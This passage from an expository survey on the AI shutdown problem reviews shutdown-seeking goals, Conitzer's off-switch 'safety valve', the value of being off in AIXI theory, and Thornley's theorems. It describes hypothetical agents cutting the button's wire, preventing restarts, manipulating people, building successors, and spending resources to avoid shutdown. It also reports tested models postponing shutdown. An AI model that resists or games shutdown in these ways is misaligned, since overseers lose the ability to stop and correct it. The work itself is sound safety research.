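Goldstein and Robinson think misbehaviour would show that the developers had designed the environment badly, and that the developers could correct it in the next version. If an AI that is supposed to produce cute pictures of animals produces disturbing ones to get itself switched off, it at least fails safely, by shutting down. This argument is reasonable for disturbing pictures but not for harm that people can't undo.

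They also suggest punishing misbehaviour with a slow shutdown, in which the developers reduce the AI's computing power until it is almost off and can no longer manipulate anyone. But to an agent with a pure occurrence goal, a slow shutdown that is certain to finish is worth just as much as a fast one. The penalty works only if the AI prefers to shut down sooner or suspects that the developers will never finish.

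A footnote in the draft proposes separate buttons for a "happy" and a "sad" shutdown. The AI would aim for the first and avoid the second, and it would face the sad one if it misbehaved. This removes the reward for misbehaving, but it gives the AI a reason to stop anyone from pressing the sad button, which is the problem the proposal was meant to solve.

### What counts as being off

So far, "I am shut down" has meant whatever happens when someone presses the button. A capable agent could find other ways to make that statement true, and small changes to the wording would change what the agent does.

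| E | How the agent can achieve it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The button is pressed | Press the button | It disconnects the button first and keeps running |
| I am off | Stop running by any means | It chooses a destructive means, or its copies carry on |
| I stay off for ever | Stop running and rule out a restart | It disables anyone who could restart it |
| No copy of me runs | Stop every copy | It attacks other computers, or its near-copies carry on |

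An agent whose goal is that its shutdown button is pressed does best if the button no longer works. If the button works, the agent can press it only once and can't check that the press registered. If the agent cuts the wire first, it can check and press again. Conitzer warns that such an agent might gather resources to make sure the button is pressed, or press it repeatedly.

The goal "I am off" removes the reason to cut the wire but lets the agent shut down in any way it likes, including, in Conitzer's example, by blowing up the world. He proposes combining the two goals, so that the agent's goal is to press the button and thereby shut down. He would also have the AI prefer to do this quickly and gracefully, without otherwise changing the world much, though he accepts that "gracefully" is hard to specify.

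An agent that only wants to be off at some point does not care whether anyone restarts it later. With "I stay off for ever", its expected utility is

P(off) × P(no restart | off)

If there is a 30% chance that someone will restart the agent, a shutdown that is certain to work has an expected utility of only 0.7, and the agent gains up to 0.3 by preventing a restart. Arbital's *Shutdown utility function*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, describes an extreme case in which the AI builds another system that takes over all the matter in the universe so that nothing ever reactivates the AI.

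Goldstein and Robinson, by contrast, lean towards permanent shutdown as the safer goal. They think an AI that seeks temporary shutdown may set up defences so that nobody can disable it permanently while it is off, and that one seeking permanent shutdown may have less reason to entrench itself. But an AI needs such defences only if it has a reason to run again, such as a secondary goal of making paperclips. An AI that only wants to be off once loses nothing if it is permanently disabled, so the temporary goal is safer for it to have. If the AI also has work to finish, the permanent goal may be safer.

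Training could also produce an AI that wants to shut down as many times as possible, particularly if it receives a reward for every press of the shutdown button. Like the robot that counts cups, it would always want another shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson think such an AI would be especially likely to entrench, and a commenter imagines it taking control of both switches and turning itself off and on forever.

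An AI with the goal "no copy of me runs" would not leave a duplicate to carry on its work. Arbital's *Shutdown problem* includes a similar requirement, that the AI be safely suspended to disk with no hidden copy left behind. But the AI then needs to know what counts as a copy. Goldstein and Robinson warn that an AI that regards all similar systems as itself might try to destroy the world to make sure they are all off.

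Arbital also considers making the AI indifferent, by giving every outcome the same utility. This doesn't work as a shutdown goal, because the AI would have no reason to choose switching itself off over any other action. Its internal processes might carry on and do something harmful.

Shutdown is therefore fairly easy to define, but a harmless way of reaching it is much harder to define. *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire*, a 2023 forum post, proposes a similar trip wire and is named after a cartoon character who wants to cease existing. Its author expects "shut yourself down" to be much simpler to specify than human values as a whole. A critic in the comments replies that developers who could specify a shutdown with no copies and no side effects could use the same methods to specify the task they actually want done. The proposal depends on shutdown being unusually easy to specify,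 and neither the author nor the critic shows whether it is.

### Successors and the meaning of "itself"

An AI might also build a second system to switch it off, or to keep it off, and that system might keep running with quite different goals. Goldstein and Robinson think this is unlikely to be a serious problem. An AI that builds another AI faces the same risks as human developers, since the new AI might learn the wrong goal or behave dangerously. Because shutdown goals are a general way of making AIs safe, the first AI might well give the new one a shutdown goal too.

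This depends on whether the AI cares what its successor does. Unlike a human developer, an AI that only wants to be off doesn't have to live with a dangerous successor. It needs the successor to behave only until the AI itself has shut down. After that, the successor can do anything that doesn't affect E. If E is "I stay off for ever", the AI would want a successor that never restarts it. That successor need not shut itself down, since it could stay on to prevent others from restarting the AI.

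Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, raises a more basic objection in the discussion of the draft. Goldstein and Robinson's proposal seems to assume one program on one computer, but an agent built on a language model may consist of many separate calls to the model, possibly on other companies' machines. Gwern asks what it would mean for such an agent to shut "itself" off. A single run of the model ends anyway once it has produced its next piece of text. Erasing every copy of the model would be far more drastic, and it is unclear whether compressed or retrained versions would count as copies, or whether a new model trained with code the agent wrote would count as "itself". Over many rounds of copying and retraining, the versions that survive would be those without a shutdown goal.

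The authors reply that some language-model agents record what happens to them in a "memory stream", and that shutdown could mean that nothing more is added to it. They also expect any agent with human-level general intelligence to have some representation of what counts as itself, and they would define shutdown relative to that representation.

Gwern answers that an agent could stop writing to its memory file and carry on acting, or keep the same record somewhere else. This is a strong objection to the memory-stream definition, which describes one sign of an agent's activity rather than the activity itself. He also argues that there may be no fact about which versions are the same agent. The appeal to the agent's own idea of itself is harder to refute, but it would let the agent define the most important term in the goal. Developers could instead list the processes that must stop, though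 the list would have to cover any that the agent might start later.

### Shutdown first, work second

In Conitzer's version, the AI's primary goal is to shut down, and it can have a secondary goal of doing a task if it fails to shut down. He also allows for an AI that has only the shutdown goal and is promised shutdown for good work, as Goldstein and Robinson propose. In both cases, he would put a simple off-switch behind a deliberately weak barrier, so that any AI with abilities worrying enough to justify a shutdown could reach the switch. A much stronger barrier would separate the AI from the rest of the world. He compares this to a safety valve, which opens when the pressure gets too high.

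The valve does not depend on people noticing that an AI has become dangerous and deciding to give up its benefits. Developers can also combine it with other safety methods, such as making the secondary goal as harmless as they can.

An AI like this might waste time looking for a way to shut down. Suppose its utility is 1 if it shuts down, 0.1 if it stays on and coffee arrives, and 0 otherwise. Spending an hour looking cuts the chance of coffee from 0.9 to 0.4. If q is the chance that the hour's search succeeds, working is worth 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and looking is worth q + (1 − q) × 0.04, so the AI works if q is below about 0.05. But if shutdown has absolute priority over coffee, even a tiny q keeps it looking. Conitzer thinks developers can make it clearly best for the AI to give up after a short while, but he worries that a company might leave out the valve to save even that small amount of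 effort.

It matters that the task counts only if the AI fails to shut down. If coffee were worth 0.1 in addition to the value of shutdown, a robot with a guaranteed way to shut down would make the coffee before shutting down. That delay could be dangerous in a powerful AI with a bigger task.

The AI might also find a way to shut itself down only after years of work, when people have come to depend on it. Conitzer therefore recommends barriers that an AI will either get past at once or never. Such barriers would also discourage long searches for a way past them.

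### Conitzer's informal theorem

Conitzer describes an AI's abilities by a list of scores, one for each ability. One list is lower than another if every score on it is lower. He argues that developers will never create a dangerous AI if, for every dangerous list of abilities c, there is a lower list a for which four assumptions hold:

- (a) Any AI with the abilities in a, or greater ones, can reach the off-switch.
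- (b) The developers at some point try an AI whose abilities lie between a and c, and finish evaluating it before they try a stronger one.
- (c) That AI immediately goes to the switch and presses it.
- (d) The developers then immediately stop creating stronger AI.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the developers create a dangerous AI with abilities c. They must first have tried a weaker one that could reach the switch and did so at once. They would then have stopped, so they could not have created the dangerous AI. The logic is sound, but the assumptions are strong, as Conitzer acknowledges. He offers the theorem to clarify how hard it is to make the setup foolproof.

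The developers can satisfy (a) only if they anticipate every dangerous ability. For example, an AI that is very good at persuading people but bad at programming needs a way to reach the switch by persuasion alone. If it can manipulate people but can't reach the switch, Conitzer would say that the barrier is too strong. But the developers might learn this only after the AI has manipulated someone.

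Assumption (b) rules out sudden jumps. Suppose that persuasion becomes dangerous at a score of 8 and that an AI needs a score of 5 to reach the switch. The developers have to test an AI that scores 6 or 7 before they build one that scores 8. If they go straight from a model that scores 4 to one that scores 8, the valve gives no warning.

Whether a real AI would press the switch immediately, as (c) requires, depends on what it learns in training. Gwern doubts that an AI rewarded for pressing a button in one simple environment would look for a button anywhere else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes another way training could fail. People judging an AI's behaviour tend to approve of steps towards a goal as well as the goal itself, and the AI may learn to value the steps for their own sake. If it gets credit for moving towards shutdown,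 it may stay on to keep collecting that credit. Marklund and colleagues prove that even slight confusion of this kind can be disastrous in a simple model where the goal is hard to revisit and the step before it is easy to repeat. They don't model shutdown, but it fits the pattern, since an AI that has shut down can earn no more credit.

Conitzer is also concerned that an AI trained to complete every objective might put off shutdown until it has finished its task. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. The researchers inserted requests to stop into recordings of AI agents at work and gave seven current models a way to check that the requests were genuine. The models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of tests, depending on the set of tasks, and some carried on even after confirming the request. Kimi K3, for example, confirmed a scheduled shutdown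 but asked to postpone it because its work was finished but not yet submitted. None of the models had shutdown as a goal, so this is not a direct test of (c), but it shows that an unfinished task can lead a model to put off stopping when told to.

Even an AI with exactly the intended goal might delay its own shutdown to help other AIs shut down. Conitzer points out that evidential decision theory could lead to this, because it recommends the action that would be the best evidence of a good outcome. Suppose an AI has a 0.6 chance of shutting down on its own and a 0.9 chance with help from a similar AI. If it helps other AIs, it can be 90% confident that AIs like it do the same, but only 20% confident if it doesn't. Its chance of shutdown is then 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.87 if it helps and 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.66 if it doesn't. Functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were settling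 what every agent with the same decision procedure does, can also recommend helping. Causal decision theory does not, because helping others does nothing to cause the AI's own shutdown. Conitzer suggests changing the goal to shutting down "without outside help from other AIs", which might be enough to prevent the delay.

A commenter on the Mr. Meeseeks post uses similar reasoning to argue that an AI might refuse to do the work that would earn its shutdown. The AI would rather not have existed, and if AIs like it agree to work, people have a reason to create more of them. This argument applies to an AI that wants never to run, but not to one that only wants to be shut down at some point, because an AI that is never built never shuts down. The post's author suggests making the AI value having been created.

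Assumption (d) depends on the developers. An AI that shuts down before it has done any work is no use to them, and they can easily restart it behind a stronger barrier. Conitzer thinks a restart might be reasonable if the developers first study what happened and learn enough to be comfortable going ahead. If they just make the switch harder to reach, they defeat the purpose of the valve, and competition could push them to do so repeatedly. Goldstein and Robinson expect developers to learn from each early shutdown and design a better environment. But an early shutdown could mean either that the barrier was too weak or that the AI had become dangerous, and developers who want their product to work have a reason to prefer the first explanation.

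Conitzer also asks whether one could prove the weaker claim that adding a shutdown goal to other safety measures can help and never makes an AI less safe. The goal could help by luck if the developers had overlooked some dangerous ability, because the AI might develop a different one first and shut down. But the problem of provocation counts against the "never less safe" part of the claim. A coffee robot with a shutdown goal might throw a cup at its owner to get itself shut down, which it would otherwise have no reason to do.

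## How the value assigned to being off decides the matter

The coffee robot's utility function covers what happens in the world after the robot shuts down, so it already determines how good being off is. Many AI agents instead collect a reward at each step, and the rewards stop when the agent shuts down. Whether such an agent prefers to keep running depends on its shutdown value, the utility it assigns to being off. Often nobody has chosen that value deliberately.

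### Adding a constant

Adding a constant c to the utility of every history raises the expected utility of every action by c, because the probabilities of the histories sum to 1. The ranking of the actions therefore stays the same.

Adding c to the reward for every step is different, because some histories have more steps than others. A history in which the agent runs for n steps gains n × c. Suppose an agent can either run for ten more steps or shut down now:

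| Reward per step running | Reward per step off | Total if it runs | Total if it is off | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | Keeps running |
| −1 | 0 | −10 | 0 | Shuts down |
| −1 + 2 = 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | Keeps running |
| −1 + 2 = 1 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 10 | 20 | Shuts down |

Adding 2 to every reward that the agent in the second row collects while running turns it into the agent in the first row. If each step it spends off also gains 2, the totals for running and for shutting down both rise by 20, and it still shuts down. The sign of the rewards therefore matters only because the value of being off stays at zero. Multiplying the rewards by a positive number doesn't change the agent's choice, so an agent that loses 5 a step shuts down just as one that loses 1 does.

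Adding a constant to the reward at each step can also spoil an occurrence goal. Suppose the coffee robot receives a reward of 1 when the coffee arrives and nothing before or after. If its designer adds 0.01 to every step up to the delivery, the robot gains by delaying the delivery. If the designer subtracts 0.01 instead, the robot does best to hurry, or to shut down at once if the coffee would take more than 100 steps.

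Engineers sometimes add a constant to the reward on purpose. *HuMBLE* (2026), a method for training robots to move, includes a fixed positive "survival reward" at each step to discourage the robot from ending a training episode early. Without this bonus, a robot that mostly receives penalties for things like jerky movements might do best by falling over immediately.

The constant can also enter a reward function by accident. Developers often learn a reward function from people's choices between pairs of short clips of behaviour. If the clips are equally long, adding a constant to every step raises both totals by the same amount, so the choices contain no information about the constant. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that the constant is then arbitrary but can change whether ending the task is desirable. One remedy it describes is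 to treat each history as continuing forever after the task ends, with a reward of 0 at every further step, which gives the learned rewards a fixed point of comparison.

Designers can also adjust the shutdown value directly. *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) treats the value of a task's final state as a setting to tune. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, a final state worth V is equivalent to a state that gives a reward of (1 − γ)V at every step for ever. In the paper's example, an agent can go round a loop for ever, losing 1 and then gaining γ on each round, or leave at the halfway point by losing another 1. If γ is 0.9 and the final state is worth 0, looping is worth −1 and leaving is worth −1.9, so the agent loops even though each round is a net loss. An agent that loses by running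 may thus keep running if stopping would lose it more. If the final state is instead worth 2, leaving is worth −1.9 + 0.81 × 2 = −0.28, and the agent leaves.

### AIXI and missing probability

The most general results about shutdown value concern AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that because AIXI doesn't know how its environment works, it treats every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives simpler ones exponentially more weight. A hypothesis whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. AIXI shifts weight towards the hypotheses that best predict its percepts, and picks the actions with the highest expected future reward. AIXI is not computable, so no real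 machine can implement it.

Some programs stop producing percepts, either by halting or by running forever without further output. No algorithm can identify all of these programs in advance, so AIXI has to include them. As a result, a hypothesis may be a semimeasure, meaning that the probabilities it gives the possible next percepts can sum to less than 1. If they always sum to 1, it is also a measure. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) explains that the wider class of semimeasures has the advantage of containing a universal member. For any other member, the universal one gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other member gives it.

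The missing probability for a semimeasure ν, after a history h and an action a, is

L(h, a) = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a), summed over all possible next percepts e

For example, if a hypothesis gives probability 0.6 to a percept with reward 5 and 0.3 to a percept with reward 2, the missing probability is 0.1.

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter interpret this number as the chance that the agent dies. An agent in this theory is a rule for choosing an action after each new percept, so if no percept comes, the agent never acts again, which is shutdown in the usual sense. This interpretation can represent any sequence of death probabilities, because each sequence has a matching semimeasure.

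Another approach represents death as a state that the agent can never leave and in which it always receives the same percept. Martin and colleagues prove that the two approaches are equivalent if the reward in that state is 0. They take any environment whose probabilities sum to less than 1, add a death percept with exactly the missing probability, and make it repeat for ever once it appears. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also assigns the missing probability to an extra symbol.

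The theorem is that every policy, or complete rule for acting, has the same value in both environments. At time t that value is

V = (1/Γ) × Σ γ(k) × r(k) × ν(percepts from t to k | history, actions)

where the sum covers every step k from t onwards and every possible run of percepts up to k. Here r(k) is the reward at step k, γ(k) is how much that step counts, and Γ is the total of these weights from t onwards. A reward that never arrives adds nothing to the sum, and neither does a reward of 0. In the example, the next step is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.6 either way. The agent therefore behaves as if being off were worth 0, even though nobody has written that number down.

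### Positive and negative rewards

Martin and colleagues first consider an agent that knows its true environment. They assume that at least one available action has a value other than 0, since otherwise the agent may have nothing to decide. Their first theorem shows that if rewards are also bounded and never negative, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain immediate death, because that action is worth 0 and some other action must be worth more.

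Their second theorem assumes that all rewards are negative. The agent then takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death if one is available, because death has a value of 0 and every alternative is worth less. Changing the reward range from between −1 and 0 to between 0 and 1 makes death the worst possible outcome instead of the best.

Both theorems concern certain death, but an agent with positive rewards may still accept a risk of death. Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which a cautious action earns 1 at each step and a perilous one earns 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the history before the reward arrives. Rewards at successive steps are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always being cautious is worth 1, while always taking the perilous action is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, so the agent is cautious. If the chance of death at each step were below 1/3, it would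 take the risk.

Now subtract 3 from both rewards, so that caution earns −2 and peril earns −1. Caution is worth −2 and peril is worth −1/3, so the agent chooses peril. The general rule, when a designer adds c to every reward, is

new V = old V + c × S

where S is the share of its weighted future that the agent expects to be running. S is 1 for the cautious policy and 1/3 for the perilous one, so subtracting 3 costs the cautious policy 3 and the perilous one only 1.

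Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a trip wire, so that an agent would destroy itself once it was competent enough, rather than keep improving itself towards superintelligence. The proposal resembles the shutdown goals of Goldstein and Robinson and of Conitzer, and like Conitzer's valve it does not require anyone to define what counts as too dangerous. But an agent that receives a reward of -1 at every step has reason to stop as soon as possible, while an agent whose only goal is to be off at some point has no reason to hurry.

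A suicidal agent would also have reason to prevent a restart, as would an agent whose goal is to stay off for ever. Martin and colleagues' theorems do not cover this because death is permanent in their model. The researchers acknowledge that a suicidal agent would be a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge.

### Growing confidence in survival

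Unlike the agent in those two theorems, AIXI has to estimate its chance of dying. Martin and colleagues call an environment safe if it never has any missing probability. They prove that if the true environment is computable and safe, AIXI's estimate tends to 0 with probability 1.

Risky environments give a stranger result. For every risky environment there is a safe version, which gives the percepts the same relative probabilities but rescales them to sum to 1. If AIXI considers both, each step it survives changes the ratio between its beliefs in them:

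new ratio of risky to safe = old ratio × (1 − L)

where L is the risky environment's missing probability at that step. The ratio can fall or stay the same, but it can never rise.

Suppose AIXI considers only these two hypotheses, starts with equal probability on each, and the risky one has a 10% chance of death at each step. After ten steps, the ratio of the risky hypothesis's probability to the other's is 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 0.35. AIXI then gives the risky hypothesis a probability of 26% and estimates a 2.6% chance of dying at the next step. After 50 steps its estimate is about 0.05%, although the chance is still 10% if the environment is risky.

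This reasoning is correct, since survival is evidence of safety. But the only event that would favour the risky hypothesis is the agent's death, and the agent can't learn from that. Martin and colleagues describe this as an observation selection effect.

They also prove that if the true environment is computable and risky, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the path it actually follows tends to 0, whatever actions it takes. This proof depends on the way AIXI weights hypotheses by simplicity, while the result about the ratio holds for other weightings too. The limit is informative only where the agent has some chance of surviving for ever. An agent that faces a 10% risk of dying at every step has no chance of this, so the gradual change in its beliefs matters more.

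AIXI becomes confident only about risks it has taken. In another example, one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff. An AIXI agent that never jumps follows a path on which L is 0, so it gets no evidence about the jump and can go on believing that jumping would kill it. It may become sure that it will live forever without concluding that it would survive any action.

For a shutdown-averse agent, preventing shutdown is worth p × D, where p is the probability that it would otherwise be shut down and D is how much worse it rates being off than staying on. Each time a possible shutdown doesn't happen, p falls, so a robot whose owner often reaches for the button but never presses it has less and less reason to interfere. A shutdown-seeking agent that presses a switch and keeps running will become less confident that the switch works and may look for another way to shut down.

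### Rescaling the probabilities

Mathematicians can turn any semimeasure that always predicts something into a measure by dividing each probability by the total:

ν_norm(e | h, a) = ν(e | h, a) / (1 − L(h, a))

In the earlier example, 0.6 and 0.3 become 2/3 and 1/3, and the next step is worth 4 instead of 3.6. The chance of death no longer affects the calculation. This amounts to applying survivors-only weighting one step at a time. Survivors-only weighting also comes up in many-worlds settings.

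With no missing probability, S is 1 for every policy. Adding a constant to the rewards then raises every policy's value equally, so the sign of the rewards no longer matters. But the agent also ignores the risk of death. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, the perilous action is now worth 2 and the cautious one 1. The agent would choose the perilous action even if the chance of death at each step were 99%, because rescaling removes that chance. If death is certain, the formula divides 0 by 0, so a rescaled agent cannot evaluate jumping off the cliff.

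The agent is therefore shutdown-neutral in one sense, since it would give up nothing to change its chance of dying. This is still a problem for its owner, because a robot that ignores the danger of breaking itself will soon break. AIXI Labs, a safety organisation that studies variants of AIXI, still lists how ideal predictors rescale their probabilities as an open problem in 2026.

### Missing probability as ignorance

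Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with death, and suggest that it may simply represent ignorance about what comes next. A program may stop making predictions for reasons unrelated to the agent's hardware, and another may predict that the hardware will break and that the agent will then receive blank percepts forever.

Extending AIXI from sums of rewards to other utility functions over histories raises the question of what utility to give a history that ends early. A sum of rewards settles this automatically, by counting the rewards so far and nothing afterwards. With other utility functions, a designer who treats missing probability (the amount by which the agent's probabilities for what comes next fall short of one) as the chance of death could choose any value for shutdown, including one that makes running and stopping equally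 good, as some proposals for shutdown buttons do.

Their extension requires the utility function to be continuous, which means that the range of utilities still possible narrows to a single value as a history unfolds. "Coffee arrives before ten" meets this condition, but "coffee arrives at some point" does not, because after any wait without coffee the utility could still turn out to be 0 or 1. Without continuity there may be no best policy. Suppose the robot can try to make coffee only once, and an attempt at step t succeeds with probability 1 − 1/t. Waiting one more step always improves its chances, but waiting forever guarantees failure. Wyeth and Hutter give an example with the same structure, using rewards instead of probabilities.

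If missing probability means ignorance, a semimeasure no longer describes a single set of probabilities. It describes every measure that gives each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. In effect, the missing probability could belong to any of the ways the history might continue. The Choquet integral, a generalisation of expected value, evaluates the agent's prospects using the least favourable of these measures. For a utility function u that is never negative, it is

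C(u) = ∫ ν(u ≥ b) db, for b from 0 to infinity

where ν(u ≥ b) is the probability that utility is at least b.

In the example with a 0.6 chance of 5 and a 0.3 chance of 2, if no other rewards are possible, utility is certain to be at least 2. The integral therefore gains 2 × 1 = 2 between b = 0 and b = 2, and 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 between b = 2 and b = 5, for a total of 3.8. Assigning the missing 0.1 to the worse reward gives the same answer, since 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8. The Choquet integral thus treats a history that stops early as if it continued in the worst possible way.

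If all rewards are at least 0 and a reward of 0 is possible, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 for ever. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral then gives the same value as treating missing probability as death. With other rewards the two can disagree, as they do for the cautious and perilous actions:

| Treatment of missing probability | Rewards 1 and 2: caution | Rewards 1 and 2: peril | Rewards −2 and −1: caution | Rewards −2 and −1: peril |
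|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, worth 0 | 1 | 2/3 | −2 | −1/3 |
| Ignorance (Choquet integral) | 1 | 4/3 | −2 | −5/3 |
| Rescaled | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 |

Adding a constant to the rewards changes an agent's choice only if the agent treats missing probability as death. With the Choquet integral, the value of an early end shifts along with all the other values, so the choice stays the same. In this example, the agent using the Choquet integral chooses peril, because at worst it then receives the lower reward forever, which is all that caution offers.

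Suppose rewards range from −1 to 0 and an agent expects to lose 0.2 at each step. If missing probability means death, which is worth 0, the agent prefers to stop, since 0 is better than −0.2. With the Choquet integral, a certain end counts as losing 1 at every step, so the agent keeps running. Whatever the sign of the rewards, an agent using the Choquet integral never prefers a certain end to an action with a better expected result than the worst possible one, so it does not become the suicidal agent that Martin and colleagues describe.

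The same rule can reverse the preferences of an agent with an occurrence goal. Suppose a robot's only goal is never to spill coffee itself this week. It has a 0.95 chance of success if it runs and is certain to succeed if it shuts down, because it can't spill anything while it is off. If its histories end at shutdown, however, the worst continuation is one in which it spills coffee, so the Choquet integral gives shutdown a utility of 0 instead of 1. This misplaced pessimism changes D from −0.05 to 0.95, and the robot avoids shutdown when it should seek it.

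The Choquet integral has a technical advantage. If a program can produce ever better lower estimates of a non-negative utility function, a program can do the same for its Choquet value. This is not generally possible when missing probability is treated as death and some rewards are negative. But Wyeth and Hutter concede that viewing missing probability as ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst. An agent can't steer events it can't predict, so those events will probably go less well for it than the ones it controls. This supports some pessimism, but only enough to expect an ordinary result rather than the worst possible one. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a note accompanying the paper, Wyeth describes the work as an early version without complete proofs and says that any application to safety would come much later.

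AIXI may not need missing probability. In a 2026 post, *An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures*, Wyeth proves that one can combine all the computable measures, and no other semimeasures, into a single predictor that a program can approximate ever more closely. An agent that used this predictor would have no histories that end early, so it would have to represent its own shutdown as a stream of percepts, such as an endless blank screen. Its designer would then have to decide what utility to assign to a blank screen.

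## Why agents are rarely neutral about shutdown

A designer who can choose the value of being off might try to choose one that makes the agent neutral about shutdown. Thornley proves three theorems that suggest this is harder than it looks, even for agents whose preferences do not fit a utility function. They concern what he calls the shutdown problem, which is to design a powerful agent that:

1. shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button,
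2. does not try to prevent or cause a press, and
3. otherwise pursues its goals competently.

An agent that does nothing can easily meet the first two requirements, so the hard part is meeting the third as well. Thornley also points out that safe but useless agents would not solve the problem, because developers might instead build useful ones that resist shutdown.

### A choice about the button

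Thornley's First Theorem is about a general version of the coffee robot's choice:

| Action | Probability of a press |
|---|---|
| Prevent: try to stop anyone pressing the button | f |
| Leave: do nothing to the button | g |
| Cause: try to bring about a press | h |

Here 0 ≤ f < g < h ≤ 1. For the coffee robot, f, g and h were 0, 0.5 and 1. The agent shuts down immediately after a press and otherwise carries on. Let P be the lottery it faces if there is a press and U the lottery it faces if there isn't. Its action changes the probability of a press but not P or U.

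The theorem depends on six assumptions. In the table, X ≽ Y means the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, X ≻ Y means it prefers X to Y, and X ~ Y means it finds them equally good.

| Assumption | In plain words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | The ranking of two lotteries does not depend on what else is available | If X ≽ Y in one set of options, then X ≽ Y in every set |
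| Backward Induction | The agent predicts what will follow each action and judges the action by that | Prevent = fP + (1 − f)U |
| Transitivity | Rankings carry over | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z |
| Better Chances | A higher chance of the preferred lottery is better | For p > q, X ≻ Y exactly when pX + (1 − p)Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Y |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between equally good lotteries changes nothing | If X ~ Y, then 0.1X + 0.4Y + 0.5Z ~ 0.3X + 0.2Y + 0.5Z |
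| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | Interfering with the button does not matter in itself | Histories that differ only in the choice of Prevent, Leave or Cause are equally good |

The proof begins with the two indifference assumptions. Together they imply that the agent does not care which action led to P or U, only which of the two it gets. By Backward Induction, it then sees its options as three mixtures of the same two lotteries:

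Prevent = fP + (1 − f)U

Leave = gP + (1 − g)U

Cause = hP + (1 − h)U

If the agent prefers U, Better Chances implies that it wants Prevent, the mixture with the highest probability of U. If it prefers P, it chooses Cause. It has a reason to interfere unless it has no preference between P and U.

In this setting the agent gives up nothing by interfering, but an agent that maximises expected utility would interfere even if it had to give something up. It would choose Prevent over Leave as long as the utility it gave up was less than (g − f) × D.

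The theorem is useful to designers because it shows that an agent that reliably leaves the button alone must either violate an assumption or lack a preference between P and U. For each assumption, Thornley asks whether a useful agent could violate it and whether doing so would stop the agent from interfering. An agent that violated Backward Induction could not think even one step ahead, and one that violated Better Chances would struggle to act sensibly under uncertainty. A useful agent might be able to violate transitivity, but it is hard to see how that would stop it from interfering. At first look, he finds no assumption that clearly meets both conditions.

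### One extra coin

The Second Theorem explains why an agent seldom lacks a preference between P and U. It keeps the assumptions of Option Set Independence and transitivity and adds completeness, the condition that the agent can compare any two lotteries. If such an agent prefers neither of two lotteries, it finds them equally good, so it will prefer either one to the other once that one is improved. In symbols, if X ~ Y and X⁺ ≻ X, then X⁺ ≻ Y. Thornley gives the example of two envelopes that each contain three dollars. You don't care which one you get, but if someone adds a dollar to one, you will want that one.

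Suppose the coffee machine sometimes takes a coin without dispensing coffee, so the robot has a 0.6 chance of getting a cup. If the robot shuts down, a colleague also has a 0.6 chance of bringing one. D is then 0, so the robot has no reason to interfere with the button. If someone gives the robot an extra coin, its chance rises to 0.62 and D becomes 0.02. With f at 0.1 and g at 0.5, the robot gains 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008 by preventing a press. If the colleague gets the coin instead, D becomes −0.02, and with h at 0.9 the robot gains 0.008 by causing a press.

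To show how rare ties are, Thornley imagines an agent that discovers facts. Its life can be short or long, and in either case it can discover from 0 to 5 facts, so there are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent always prefers more facts to fewer in lives of the same length, each short life can tie with at most one long life. So at most 6 of the 36 pairs are ties, and the agent has a preference in at least 30.

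An agent with an occurrence goal has many more ties. If it only wants to discover at least one fact, it is indifferent in 26 of the 36 pairs, namely the 25 in which both histories contain a fact and the one in which neither does. But before the agent knows which history it will get, it has to compare chances of success. These can differ by any amount, so it is neutral only if they are exactly equal, as with the coffee machine. Ties are most stable when success is certain or impossible, for example when the coffee has certainly arrived and another coin can't make it more likely.

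An agent with incomplete preferences can lack a preference between two options and still lack one after either option is slightly improved. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. For example, someone might have no preference between careers as an accountant and a clown, and still have none after the accountant's salary goes up a little. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes giving up completeness so that an agent has no preference between lives of different lengths. John Wentworth and David Lorell have argued that agents with such gaps will follow strategies strictly worse than others available to them, but *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* presents theorems to show that they need not.

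### What patience adds

Interfering with a shutdown button usually takes time and energy that the agent could have spent on its goal. The Third Theorem concerns whether this loss is enough to make the agent leave the button alone. The theorem uses a number to represent how well the agent does at each step, and assumes that the agent cares only about these numbers and when shutdown happens. An agent is patient to the extent that it will accept less now in exchange for more later.

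Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and that a day with no discoveries is no better or worse for it than being off. Then

(0 today, 101 tomorrow) ≻ (50 today, 0 tomorrow) ~ (50 today, off tomorrow)

Because its preferences are transitive, the agent would give up discovering 50 facts today to stay on tomorrow and discover 101 facts. It would therefore put all the resources it needs for a good day's work into preventing shutdown.

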